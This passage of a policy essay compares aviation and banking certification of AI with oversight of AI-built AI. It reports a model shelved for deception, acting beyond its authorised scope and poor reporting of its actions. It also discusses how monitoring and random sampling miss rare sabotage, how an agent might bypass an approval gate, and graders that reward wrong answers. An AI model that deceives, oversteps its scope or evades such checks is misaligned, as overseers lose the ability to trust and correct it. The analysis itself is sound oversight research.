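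2. They set requirements for the data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and check that the data meet them. If the domain includes snow, the data must include snowy runways.
3. They train the network on the ground with one part of the data and keep a record of the process.
4. They test it on separate data, against performance measures chosen in advance.
5. They freeze the weights and transfer the network to the aircraft's computer, then show that the transfer has not degraded it. An aircraft's computer is usually less powerful than the training machines, and rounding the weights to fit it can change some answers.
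6. They test the complete system and monitor it in service.

A network with frozen weights no longer learns once it is installed, so certifiers know they are assessing the same network that will fly. Any improvement requires a documented change. If the manufacturer changes the aircraft's computer, it must work out which parts of the assurance to repeat.

Learning assurance replaces most of what DO-178C requires for ordinary software with something related:

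| Ordinary software | Learned component |
|---|---|
| A requirement behind each piece of code | Requirements for the data and for performance |
| Links from requirements to code | Links from each version of the network to its data and training |
| Tests that reach all the code | Data that represent all the operating conditions |
| A design that a reviewer can read | Tools that show which inputs influenced an output |

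The records in the second row could help an investigator find the cause of a failure. If the camera kept missing runways with faded markings, the records might show that somebody had labelled those pictures wrongly. But they describe how the developers produced the network, not how it recognises a runway.

### A limit on how wrong the network can be

EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how badly the network might perform on new data. Developers can try to derive this limit from theory, using measures of the network's complexity, or from tests. The simplest test-based limit uses the same arithmetic that testers apply to ordinary software that has run without failure. If a network makes no mistakes on n independent examples, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. For example, if it misses no runways in 3,000 independent pictures, its true miss rate is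 probably below one in a thousand.

This reasoning requires the pictures to be independent and to resemble what the camera will record in service. Ten thousand frames from 20 landings are not independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a tester may learn little more from them than from 20 well-chosen pictures. Resemblance is harder to check, because developers can sample past flights but not next year's weather or the new lights an airport will install. EASA therefore ties the evidence to a declared set of operating conditions, and the limit does not apply outside them.

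### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA wants explanations of an AI system's results to be understandable, reliable and relevant, with detail and timing that suit the person who needs them.

Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to know how inputs relate to outputs, and where the network performs badly or has picked up a bias. For the runway camera, a heatmap might show which parts of a picture most affected the network's answer. If those parts included a row of trees beside the runway, the developers would have a reason to collect pictures of runways without trees. Like the Shapley values used on credit models, a heatmap shows what affected the answer but not whether the network used it sensibly.

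Pilots need much less information, but they need it quickly. During a landing, a warning that the system can no longer detect the runway would help a pilot more than a heatmap, which would be useless.

EASA wants developers to open the "AI black box" as far as practicable, but accepts that this may not be enough. Any remaining risk has to be handled in other ways, such as surrounding the network with conventional software. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation described layers of hardware and software that detect a fault in a network, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode.

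A monitor of this kind can be simple enough to certify in the normal way. In the altitude example, it could reject any recommendation above the aircraft's ceiling. But it would accept the mistaken figure of 33,900 feet, because that is a possible altitude. A monitor protects only against errors that somebody has anticipated and can describe as a rule, and manufacturers often choose a network because the rules are hard to write.

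### What EASA refuses

EASA's firmest response to the opacity of neural networks is to limit where manufacturers may use them. It will not initially accept learned components at design assurance levels A or B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It will accept unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at Level D, partly because methods for limiting its error on new data are less mature.

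Manufacturers can sometimes give one part of a system a lower assurance level than the whole. EASA does not allow this within a learned component, where every part must meet the component's full level.

A separate scale measures how much authority an AI system has. At Level 1, it helps a person who makes every decision. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it acts with little or no supervision. A system can score low for authority and high for potential harm. For example, a display that only advises the pilot could cause a crash if the pilot relied on it in fog.

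EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA aims to allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas" (quoted in Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). The proposal keeps the two main restrictions, which EASA describes in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* as initially limiting how critical AI systems can be and barring safety-related systems from continuing to learn in use.

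Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not issued its responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, which will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation, was also still to come.

In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its third concept paper. EASA (2026) said the paper would add Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge). A blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two proposals that would loosen the current limits. One would let developers use existing large language models, under strict limits on criticality. The other would lower the required assurance level by one for an AI system that makes flying safer overall, though never where its failure could have the most catastrophic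 effects. An EASA board would decide.

The second idea is reasonable. A warning system that prevents ten accidents and causes one is worth having, but certification has traditionally given no credit for the accidents prevented. However, someone has to estimate the benefit before the system enters service, and the manufacturer will probably have both the most data and the strongest interest in a high estimate. The "shadow operations" suggested in the draft, in which a system runs on real flights without influencing them, could provide better evidence.

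### A small network that recommends altitudes

The FAA started with individual projects instead. Its 2024 roadmap favours working within existing procedures and starting with uses where mistakes matter little, and it sets no detailed rules. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before installation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and the FAA will begin with the first kind. The roadmap also warns against personifying AI, since responsibility has to stay with the people who design it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the FAA's position, developers will have to show that people can understand or oversee an AI system's decisions. This wording allows people to oversee a system without understanding its decisions.

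When existing guidance doesn't fit a new technology, the FAA can agree with the applicant on how to show compliance and record the agreement in an "issue paper". The leading example for neural networks is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. Collins used a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed a lot of computing power.

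Collins first gave the FAA a white paper covering:

- the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate
- where the training data came from, how Collins had selected them, and the tools and settings it used for training
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA agreed that these kinds of evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and approved an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. The agency did not relax the requirements for the network even though the network was only one part of a larger piece of software. Kyle Ford of Collins said they "started small," as Evans reports. The work with the FAA took more than a year, he said, and aimed to test the route to certification, since the function itself was not new.

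Both published accounts come from Collins staff, who have an interest in presenting the project as a success. The agreement is real, but it covers how to show compliance, and neither account mentions an aircraft flying with the network.

Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The function is at Level D, where DO-178C requires neither of the two checks that fail on neural networks. Collins also had a conventional algorithm for the same job, so its engineers could presumably generate as many correct answers as they wanted to compare with the network's. A runway camera has no such reference. A pilot can also ignore the network's advice if it is poor. The project was a good way to work out what evidence to file, but it doesn't show that the same evidence would be enough for a network that could cause serious harm.

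For future projects, the FAA has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence:

| Characteristic | What the applicant has to establish |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected answers in the data |
| Behaviour | What the network does inside and outside its intended conditions |
| Expected error | How large its errors are likely to be in use |
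| Confidence | How good each output is, in statistical terms |
| Sensitivity | How far the output moves when an input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs |

Applicants can measure some of these directly. In the invented altitude network, warming the air by another degree lowers the recommendation by 30 feet. If the drop were 3,000 feet, an engineer would want to know why, even without understanding any of the weights.

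The FAA has sponsored a different approach, which requires a reasoned argument for each system. Paul, Prince and colleagues tried this on a hypothetical AI system that helps to line an aircraft up with the runway, using a framework called Overarching Properties. Developers using the framework argue that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves that way, and that anything extra in the system is harmless. The last argument is hard to make for a neural network, because nobody can identify what is extra.

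### A joint standard that keeps slipping

Manufacturers want one set of rules, since most aircraft need approval on both sides of the Atlantic. In 2019, SAE International, a US-based standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. By August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and in October 2026 its page on EUROCAE's site, *WG-114*, still showed a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting documents, including worked examples, are due in mid-2027.

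The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before installation, and only up to Level C. The committee has not agreed on any guidance for Levels A and B. It has left human factors and information security to other documents. DO-178C will still apply to the code that runs the network.

Both regulators have reservations about the draft standard. EASA is concerned about timing because it needs the standard to support its own rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on evaluating the finished product. The objection is reasonable, because a careful team with well-kept data can still train a bad network. But test results can look good for the wrong reasons, and knowing the data is one of the few ways to detect this, so a certifier would want evidence about both the development process and the finished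 network.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first approvals of learned functions by the end of 2025, under project-specific conditions. In a paper for a September 2026 aviation conference, EASA (2026) listed its guidance, research and proposed rules on AI but no approved product. Collins's agreement with the FAA therefore remains the clearest public step either regulator has taken towards approval. More autonomous systems may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any system at AI Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

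### Why the limit on criticality carries so much weight

Under learning assurance, certifiers no longer expect anyone to explain why each part of the design is there. Instead, they get statistical evidence of how the network behaves, and better knowledge of its data and training than ordinary software projects need. This is enough for some purposes, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of which ones.

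Aviation regulators associate each assurance level with a rough limit on how often the failure should happen. The table shows how many failure-free hours would give 95% confidence of meeting it, for aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year:

| Level | Failure should be rarer than about | Failure-free hours needed | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | One aircraft for a year |
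| C | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 100 aircraft for a year |
| B | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 1,000 aircraft for ten years |
| A | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 1,000 aircraft for 1,000 years |

At Levels C and D, a manufacturer could collect this much evidence from simulations, recorded flights and trials, if they were realistic. Doing so would be very hard at Level B and is infeasible at Level A. Certifiers can examine the design of ordinary software instead, but they can do much less of this with a neural network, so they have to rely more on statistical evidence.

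EASA gives a simpler reason for the limit, which is that it has little operational experience with learned components and some methods of meeting its objectives at the highest levels do not exist yet. But the limit falls almost exactly where testing stops being practical. If better tools let engineers explain or mathematically verify a network's behaviour, EASA would have good grounds to raise the limit.

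The limit depends on engineers judging the possible harm correctly, and Boeing's MCAS shows how they can misjudge it as a function grows. An AI adviser could become more dangerous without any change to its software, because crews come to trust it and stop checking. EASA acknowledges that people may rely on AI too much and that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. A sound assessment would therefore have to consider how pilots will use the system after a year as well as on the first day.

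### Objections from manufacturers and pilots

The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents US manufacturers, argues in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that regulators should assess the whole system instead of the model inside it. It says AI should not face higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk, and that current certification methods will largely suit networks with fixed weights. Ford similarly said that pilots care whether a function works and warns them when it fails, not whether it uses a neural network.

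EASA replies that using AI cannot lower safety expectations and that the extra requirements concern evidence. A network's behaviour is hard to derive from written requirements and depends heavily on data, so certifiers need information that they don't need for ordinary software. The two sides agree on how safe a system should be but disagree about what evidence is needed to show it. The manufacturers' case is strongest at Level D, where DO-178C requires little of any software. It is weaker at Level C, because developers can't produce some of the evidence for a network that they must produce for conventional software. The joint committee, which includes many manufacturers, concluded in 2021 that traditional methods were not sufficient by themselves.

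The association also wants aviation rules not to cover bias and discrimination. EASA has less freedom here because its proposal has to implement parts of the AI Act.

Cost is a more practical complaint. Advisers to the FAA warned in 2023 that uncertainty about certification was making companies reluctant to use machine learning in new products. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that if EASA and the FAA demand different evidence, the duplicated work could make the technology uneconomic. EASA's answer is to require evidence in proportion to the risk. It would also treat the AI tools that aviation companies use in their work much like ordinary development tools, so whether a tool needs qualification would depend on whether anyone checks its output.

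The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, by contrast told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation and that calling something AI does not justify understanding it less. If EASA applied that standard strictly, it would have to reject most large neural networks. EASA instead asks for explanations suited to the task and relies on the criticality limit to keep the least understood components out of functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

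## Which mechanisms could carry over to AI-built AI

The seven cases differ in who had to understand a system, what they had to understand about it, how they showed it, and what happened if they fell short.

| Case | Who | What | How they showed it | If they fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 US bank guidance | Validators independent of the developers | A model's design, assumptions and limits | Written criticism and the changes it led to | The bank was to restrict or reject the model |
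| JPMorgan's risk model, 2012 | The bank's Model Review Group | How staff produced the figures and why they fell | A review with findings and required fixes | The group approved the model anyway |
| 2026 US bank guidance | Objective reviewers with enough expertise | The design, or mainly the behaviour where theory is little help | Interpretability measures, benchmarks, later results | Usually nothing |
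| DO-178C | Developers and independent checkers | Each requirement and the code that implements it | Traces, reviews and tests | The product may not get approval |
| Darlington | Inspectors and the regulator | Everything the shutdown software did | Tables and proofs written from the code | The reactor got no licence |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, its employees acting for the FAA, and FAA staff | What MCAS would do after a sensor failed | Safety assessments that Boeing did not update | The FAA certified the aircraft |
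| EASA's guidance on neural networks | Developers, certifiers and, in less detail, pilots | The data, the training and the network's behaviour | Data records, statistical tests, explanations | The network can't do the most critical jobs |

The requirement worked best at Darlington, where the regulator could withhold permission and was willing to do so. At JPMorgan and Boeing, some people knew about part of the problem before the approval, which went ahead anyway. AI developers would likewise need both knowledgeable reviewers and someone who has to act on what they find.

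### Whether bank and aviation rules suit AI agents

Several writers have tried to adapt these rules to AI agents. They disagree more about the procedures than about the need for an independent critic.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) argue in *Recursive Governance* that the usual bank procedures fit agents badly. A bank's inventory lists each model's inputs, outputs and validation status as if they were fixed, but an agent chooses its tools while it is running, may hand work to other agents, and often depends on a vendor's model that can change overnight. A validation covers only the paths the agent took during the test. They conclude that adding columns to the inventory won't help, because people would still update it too slowly. But they keep the principle that nobody should use a model before it passes validation.

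Nagaraj is more favourable to borrowing these mechanisms in a second paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026). Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists giving their own views, adapt the inventory, effective challenge, monitoring and three lines of defence to AI agents. But they find no equivalent of bank capital. Money set aside can absorb a bank's losses from a bad credit model, but it can't undo the theft of a dangerous AI model.

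Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, applies independent challenge to a whole system, including its tools, permissions and safeguards, rather than only to the model, because the same language model can be harmless in one setting and able to move money in another. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants AI auditors to follow the standards of competence and independence that auditors developed for financial reporting and cybersecurity. Her firm sells AI audits, so she would benefit from such standards.

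None of these frameworks has a record of preventing harm. Srivastava's is untested, Narayanan and Nagaraj tried theirs in a simulation, and Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers. For now, the precedents in banking, aviation and nuclear power are better evidence than these adaptations.

### Challengers who can stop a release

To meet the standard of effective challenge, an AI developer would have to give people outside the development team enough access to criticise a model and enough authority to hold it back. The closest arrangement in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

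SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described "multiple layers" of internal reviews, outside auditors and boards that read the auditors' reports (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)), an arrangement close to the banks' three lines of defence.

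The commitments are much weaker than the structure suggests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the Accord as "police yourselves". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Desai notes that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the worst risks out of the audit. As Desai describes it, the auditor reports a problem and the developer decides whether to restrict the release.

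A company can police itself if it wants to. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its actions.

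OpenAI did better here than JPMorgan, whose reviewers found a serious fault and accepted a promise to fix it later. OpenAI's staff didn't have to explain why the model was more deceptive, because evidence of its behaviour was enough to cancel the release. But OpenAI made this decision itself, and no outsider could have forced it to if its managers had disagreed with their safety team. Cancelling a release also doesn't necessarily stop a company from using the model internally. Internal use matters most for AI-built AI, because that is where one model helps to build the next.

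OpenAI has since invited four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models and safeguards on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication, which are among the subjects that Desai says the Accord leaves open. But OpenAI set up this pilot itself and could presumably end it.

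The power to dismiss challengers may matter more than who pays them. Banks pay their validators, Boeing pays the employees who act for the FAA, and AI companies will probably pay too, directly or through a levy. An auditor who could lose next year's contract over a critical report has much the same incentive problem as JPMorgan's reviewers. Since 2022, Boeing has needed the FAA's approval for each employee it newly selects to act for the agency. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the government could reject a company's choice of auditor, would have to consent before the company dismissed one, and would receive the auditor's findings at the same time as the board. The Accord's published deadlines include nothing of this kind.

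### A record of who decided what, and why

Traceability for an AI model would mean linking each dataset, code change and training decision to its author, human or AI, and to a reason. An invented entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Remove 4,000 coding tasks from the training data |
| Author | A data-cleaning agent, with its model version and instructions on file |
| Requirement | Training tasks must reward only correct answers |
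| Reason | The tasks' automatic tests rejected correct answers |
| Evidence | A rerun of the tests on 200 of the 4,000 tasks |
| Approved by | A named engineer |

A reviewer who read this entry could ask how the agent chose the 200 tasks and whether the other 3,800 had the same fault. Suppose many of the deleted tasks were impossible and had taught earlier models to admit when they could not finish a job. If the next model hid its failures more often, an investigator could use the entry to trace the problem to this deletion, which would otherwise look like one among thousands.

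Developers already have much of the information needed for such a record. Software teams routinely record who changed which line of code, and Anthropic had enough records to grade about 15,000 research tasks by how much of the work Claude led. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that software maintain the record. Their system logs each agent's underlying model, its tools, the other agents it relies on, and a digital fingerprint of its instructions. It scans for changes on a schedule and whenever someone edits an agent's configuration, and it blocks unvalidated agents from running.

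The links between agents are the most useful part for overseeing AI-built AI. In a simulation of 17 agents, when one failed validation, the system blocked the six that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and left the other ten running. An AI developer could use the same method to find every later model affected by a faulty dataset or grader.

But a fingerprint can only show which instructions an agent had, not why somebody chose them, and a critic needs that reason more than anything else in the record. An AI can easily write a fluent reason for every change, so overseers would also have to test whether the reasons were true.

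Auditors could check the reasons given for a random sample of changes. If the reasons for 299 randomly chosen changes all hold up, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the reasons are bad. This works only if the sample is random. Anthropic's staff read the most urgent transcripts each week, which is a sensible way to catch problems but can't show how common they are. Random sampling is poor at finding rare sabotage. If one change in 10,000 is malicious, a random sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including a malicious one.

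### Qualifying the AI that writes and grades

As with avionics tools, the evidence needed to qualify an AI system could depend on the harm it could do if nobody checked its output. Such a rule would divide up AI's work on other AI systems like this:

| What the AI does | What a fault could do | Nearest aviation treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests code that an engineer reviews | Little, if the review is real | No qualification |
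| Tests a finished model | Miss a fault that is already there | Lightest grade |
| Writes training code that nobody reviews | Put a fault into the model | Strictest grade for a critical system |
| Scores answers while a model is learning | Put a fault into the model | Strictest grade for a critical system |

The grader in the last row can introduce errors into a model, because in reinforcement learning the training program adjusts the model to earn higher scores. If the grader gives good marks to confident but wrong answers, the model will learn to produce them. A grader that only examines a finished model can at worst miss an error. The difference is easy to overlook because grading sounds like testing. A developer that uses one AI system for both purposes should qualify it for grading during training, which is the more dangerous use.

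Current practice includes some of the checking but not the qualification. An aviation certifier would ask what Anthropic's automated Claude reviewer has to catch, how often it does so, and whether that rate applies to the current version. Answering the first question requires a specification, which is hard to write for a tool meant to flag anything that looks wrong.

A test suite can also miss defects. In an experiment in bank validation, Ahmadi Achachlouei built an automatic system for scoring AI reviewers and later found nine defects that its own checks had missed. One early version passed all 15 of its checks, and a later one passed all 41. In one defect, the program meant to compare two models never ran one of them, so every comparison passed. In another, the program meant to detect tampering silently repaired the file it was checking. Both faults would be easy to miss because they would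 look like perfect results on a dashboard.

Qualification also applies to a fixed version of a tool, but AI companies replace their models every few months. AI developers will probably have to check most AI-written code directly, as avionics developers check a compiler's output, and reserve qualification for graders and for a few tools that rarely change.

### Limits that tighten as understanding falls

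EASA limits the use of neural networks partly because certifiers can't examine them as they would ordinary software, and the limit depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. An AI developer could similarly give a model fewer permissions when people understand it less.

A formula that Srivastava uses shows why this can work. The expected loss from a task is the chance of failure, times the chance that the failure causes harm, times the average size of that harm. Suppose a company will accept an expected loss of $1 per task. If its evidence about a model rules out only failure rates above 20%, the average failure must cost no more than $5. If better evidence rules out rates above 1%, the average failure can cost up to $100. A developer that can't improve its evidence can still reduce the cost of a failure, for example by capping what an agent may spend or sending its decisions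 to a person first.

Srivastava warns that this is not a forecasting model, and that systems can cause harm while working as designed, as MCAS did. Someone also has to estimate the chance of failure, which is hard to do for a poorly understood model.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm. In their model, detection and repair cannot bring the risk down to a strict limit, no matter how much is spent on them. This result depends largely on the assumption that a reviewer cannot intercept the irreversible action. Developers can sometimes make interception possible by requiring a person to approve the action first. The practical advice still seems sound. An agent that nobody fully understands should not have permission to publish a model's weights or delete the only copy of its training records.

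AI companies already use tiered limits, but base them mostly on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that Astra needed stronger safeguards because it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That is a good reason for stronger safeguards, but under such a rule, two equally capable models get the same treatment even if the company understands one of them much better.

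In November, OpenAI proposed something closer to an understanding requirement. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to an AI-assisted summary by ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check, according to the same summary.

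Nobody has published an agreed scale for how well people understand a model, so a rule would have to use rough levels. It might allow a developer with only test results to let a model suggest changes to its successor's training, with people checking every change. If the developer also had a complete record of how the model was made, and outside critics had failed to find a serious fault, the model might be allowed to run experiments within a fixed budget. Permission for the model to change its successor's training unsupervised would come last, if at all. The best argument for such a scheme is that it gives companies a commercial reason to pay for research into how their models work.

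### Small enough to read, or proved by machine

Nobody can make a frontier model as simple as the Darlington software, but developers can sometimes keep the software around it simple. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes, which isolate a model during research, and safeguards, which block or monitor its actions later. These controls are mostly conventional engineering. A developer that designed for inspection would keep the most important ones small, separate from the model, and stable enough for somebody to read.

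AI could also prove properties of AI-built systems. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published in October 2026, reports that Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in the code first. Few organisations used to attempt this kind of work because it was so expensive. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

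A separate program checks every step of these AI-written proofs and will reject a bad proof whoever produced it. This makes proofs one of the few kinds of AI work that people can rely on without trusting or understanding the AI.

Engineers still have to understand what Claude proved. In one case, it proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An engineer who wants to use the library should ask whether her own program will run several threads at once, receive larger inputs, or use the library differently from the test programs. She should also know that a program without memory errors can still give the wrong answer.

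The same applies to an AI developer's controls. A small program, the gate, could decide whether an agent may change the training data, and its designers could prove that it never allows a change without an approval on file. The proof would still be correct if the gate refused every change, though people would soon notice that. It would also be correct if the agent could write approvals itself or reach the data without going through the gate, and these flaws are much harder to notice. With the proof, a reviewer no longer has to read the gate's code, but still has to know who can create an approval and whether every change passes through the gate.

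People should therefore choose the properties, or at least be able to explain why they are the right ones. If an AI both chose the properties and wrote the proofs, it could prove many statements that had little to do with safety. Proofs of the surrounding software also cannot show that the model inside is honest. Proving that would first require a definition of honesty precise enough for a proof checker.

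### Safety cases and the duty in Article 14

A safety case can include claims that nobody can prove, because it can rest on several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

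Part of an invented case shows where this difficulty arises. The overall claim is that a model in training cannot affect computers outside the laboratory:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model can't send data out of its sandbox | A proof about the network filter, and failed break-out attempts by outside testers |
| If it tried, people would notice and stop it | Results of drills with planted attempts |
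| Both claims will still hold after another month of training | Trends from earlier models |

Engineers can do a good deal to support the first two claims. The third depends on a prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet, and earlier models may be a poor guide to it. The safety case doesn't solve this problem, but it shows critics which step is weak. A possible remedy is to train for a week and then renew the case.

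Safety documents can go out of date without anyone noticing. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and never redid the software's safety analysis. Srivastava proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the system version it applies to, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. A change would then invalidate only the evidence that relied on the old design. Under this scheme, Boeing's Revision D should have automatically invalidated the analysis for Revision C. In the invented case, a new network filter would invalidate the proof but not necessarily the results of the drills.

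Most AI safety cases have no outside reviewer with the power to reject them. Britain's nuclear inspectorate could withhold consent for Sizewell B's protection software until it had an acceptable safety case. OpenAI presents its guidelines as early best practices and says it is working on a framework. Unless an outsider has to accept the safety case before training can continue, the developer is left to judge its own case.

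The EU has written an understanding requirement into law, but it applies to the people who use AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Overseers must also be able to notice malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They need to know the system's purpose, limits and behaviour, but not how its internals work. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, similar to the competence and influence that US bank supervisors wanted in 2011. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

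The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

Even then, Article 14 would do little about AI-built AI. The Act doesn't list designing or training other AI systems as a high-risk use, and it largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. If Claude designed a credit model for a European bank, the bank would need overseers who understood the model's limits, but Article 14 wouldn't require anyone to understand how Claude had designed it. A rule for AI developers could still start from Article 14's wording and require the named people who supervise an AI system doing research to understand its capacities and limitations and have the authority to stop it.

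### Whether AI may do the challenging

AI already produces more code and experiments than people can review, so developers will want AI reviewers. The Claude reviewer at Anthropic is an early example. Developers need a way to tell whether such a reviewer adds anything.

Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes giving an AI agent credit only for the faults it finds that a fixed set of automatic tests has missed. The usual comparison, between a reviewer with an AI agent and a reviewer without one, can overstate the agent's contribution. Introducing an agent often also means digitising the records and automating the routine tests, and those changes would have exposed many of the faults without the agent.

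To show the difference, Ahmadi Achachlouei scripted five imaginary reviewers and scored them on six versions of a credit scorecard. The fixed tests reported three of the five faults in these versions.

| Scripted reviewer | Faults found (of 5) | Faults beyond the fixed tests (of 2) | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the tests report | 3 | 0 | None |
| Escalates everything | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary actions |
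| Treats harmless differences as faults | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms |
| Believes the developer | 3 | 0 | Endorsed 3 false statements |
| Ideal | 5 | 2 | None |

The first four reviewers look equally good if we count only the faults they found. But none of them found anything new, and the one that accepted the developer's claims would be dangerous in practice. Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote both the reviewers and the marking rules, so the exercise tests the scoring method. Nobody has yet used that method to score a real AI agent.

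If an agent finds a fault that a fixed test could have caught, the bank adds that test before the next round and credits the agent with the discovery. The agent then has to find something else. This seems especially valuable for AI developers because it turns discoveries by an AI reviewer that people may not understand into tests they can read and rerun.

A good average score doesn't rule out rare, serious mistakes. The arithmetic of failure-free tests applies here too. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 22% for 12 trials and 1% for 299. The trials must differ substantially, because ten variations on one scorecard provide little more evidence than one. Ahmadi Achachlouei's planned pilot has 12 families of cases, so even a perfect result would not rule out a failure rate of one in five.

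Cost will probably limit the use of AI reviewers less at AI developers than at banks. In one of Ahmadi Achachlouei's examples, an agent costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per review, and staff cost $150 an hour. The agent has to save 67 staff hours per review to break even over 10 reviews, or 14 hours over 50. At the same prices, an AI company with 1,000 reviews to do would break even if the agent saved about 80 minutes per review. Such a company will have a good financial case for AI reviewers long before it has 299 clean trials for each kind of serious mistake.

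Using several AI reviewers helps less than it seems to if they share an underlying model. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults. If their misses were independent, all three of three reviewers would miss only one fault in 1,000. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot in the shared model, three reviewers, or even a hundred, will still miss about 5% of faults. Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that when a fleet of agents runs on one model, the shared risk does not shrink as the fleet grows. A company that has Claude review Claude's code should therefore add a reviewer from another developer, although models trained on similar data may also share some blind spots.

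AI can reasonably do much of the searching for faults on these terms, but it should not make the final decision. Ahmadi Achachlouei would let agents propose findings, tests and requests for evidence, but never decide how serious a fault is, close a finding or approve a model. People would make those decisions, and they would have to understand an agent's finding well enough to disagree with it.

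## Where the analogy with AI-built AI fails

Bank validators, avionics certifiers and the Darlington inspectors worked under conditions they rarely had to think about. Someone had written down what the system was for, and the system stayed the same while they examined it. They knew roughly as much as the builders and usually had government backing. AI-built AI weakens all of these conditions, though in some cases it differs less from older technology than it seems to.

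### Nothing to trace to

Tracing starts from a requirement, such as the rule that spoilers open only on the ground. A general-purpose model has no equivalent, because its developer wants it to handle whatever people ask, and nobody can list those requests in advance.

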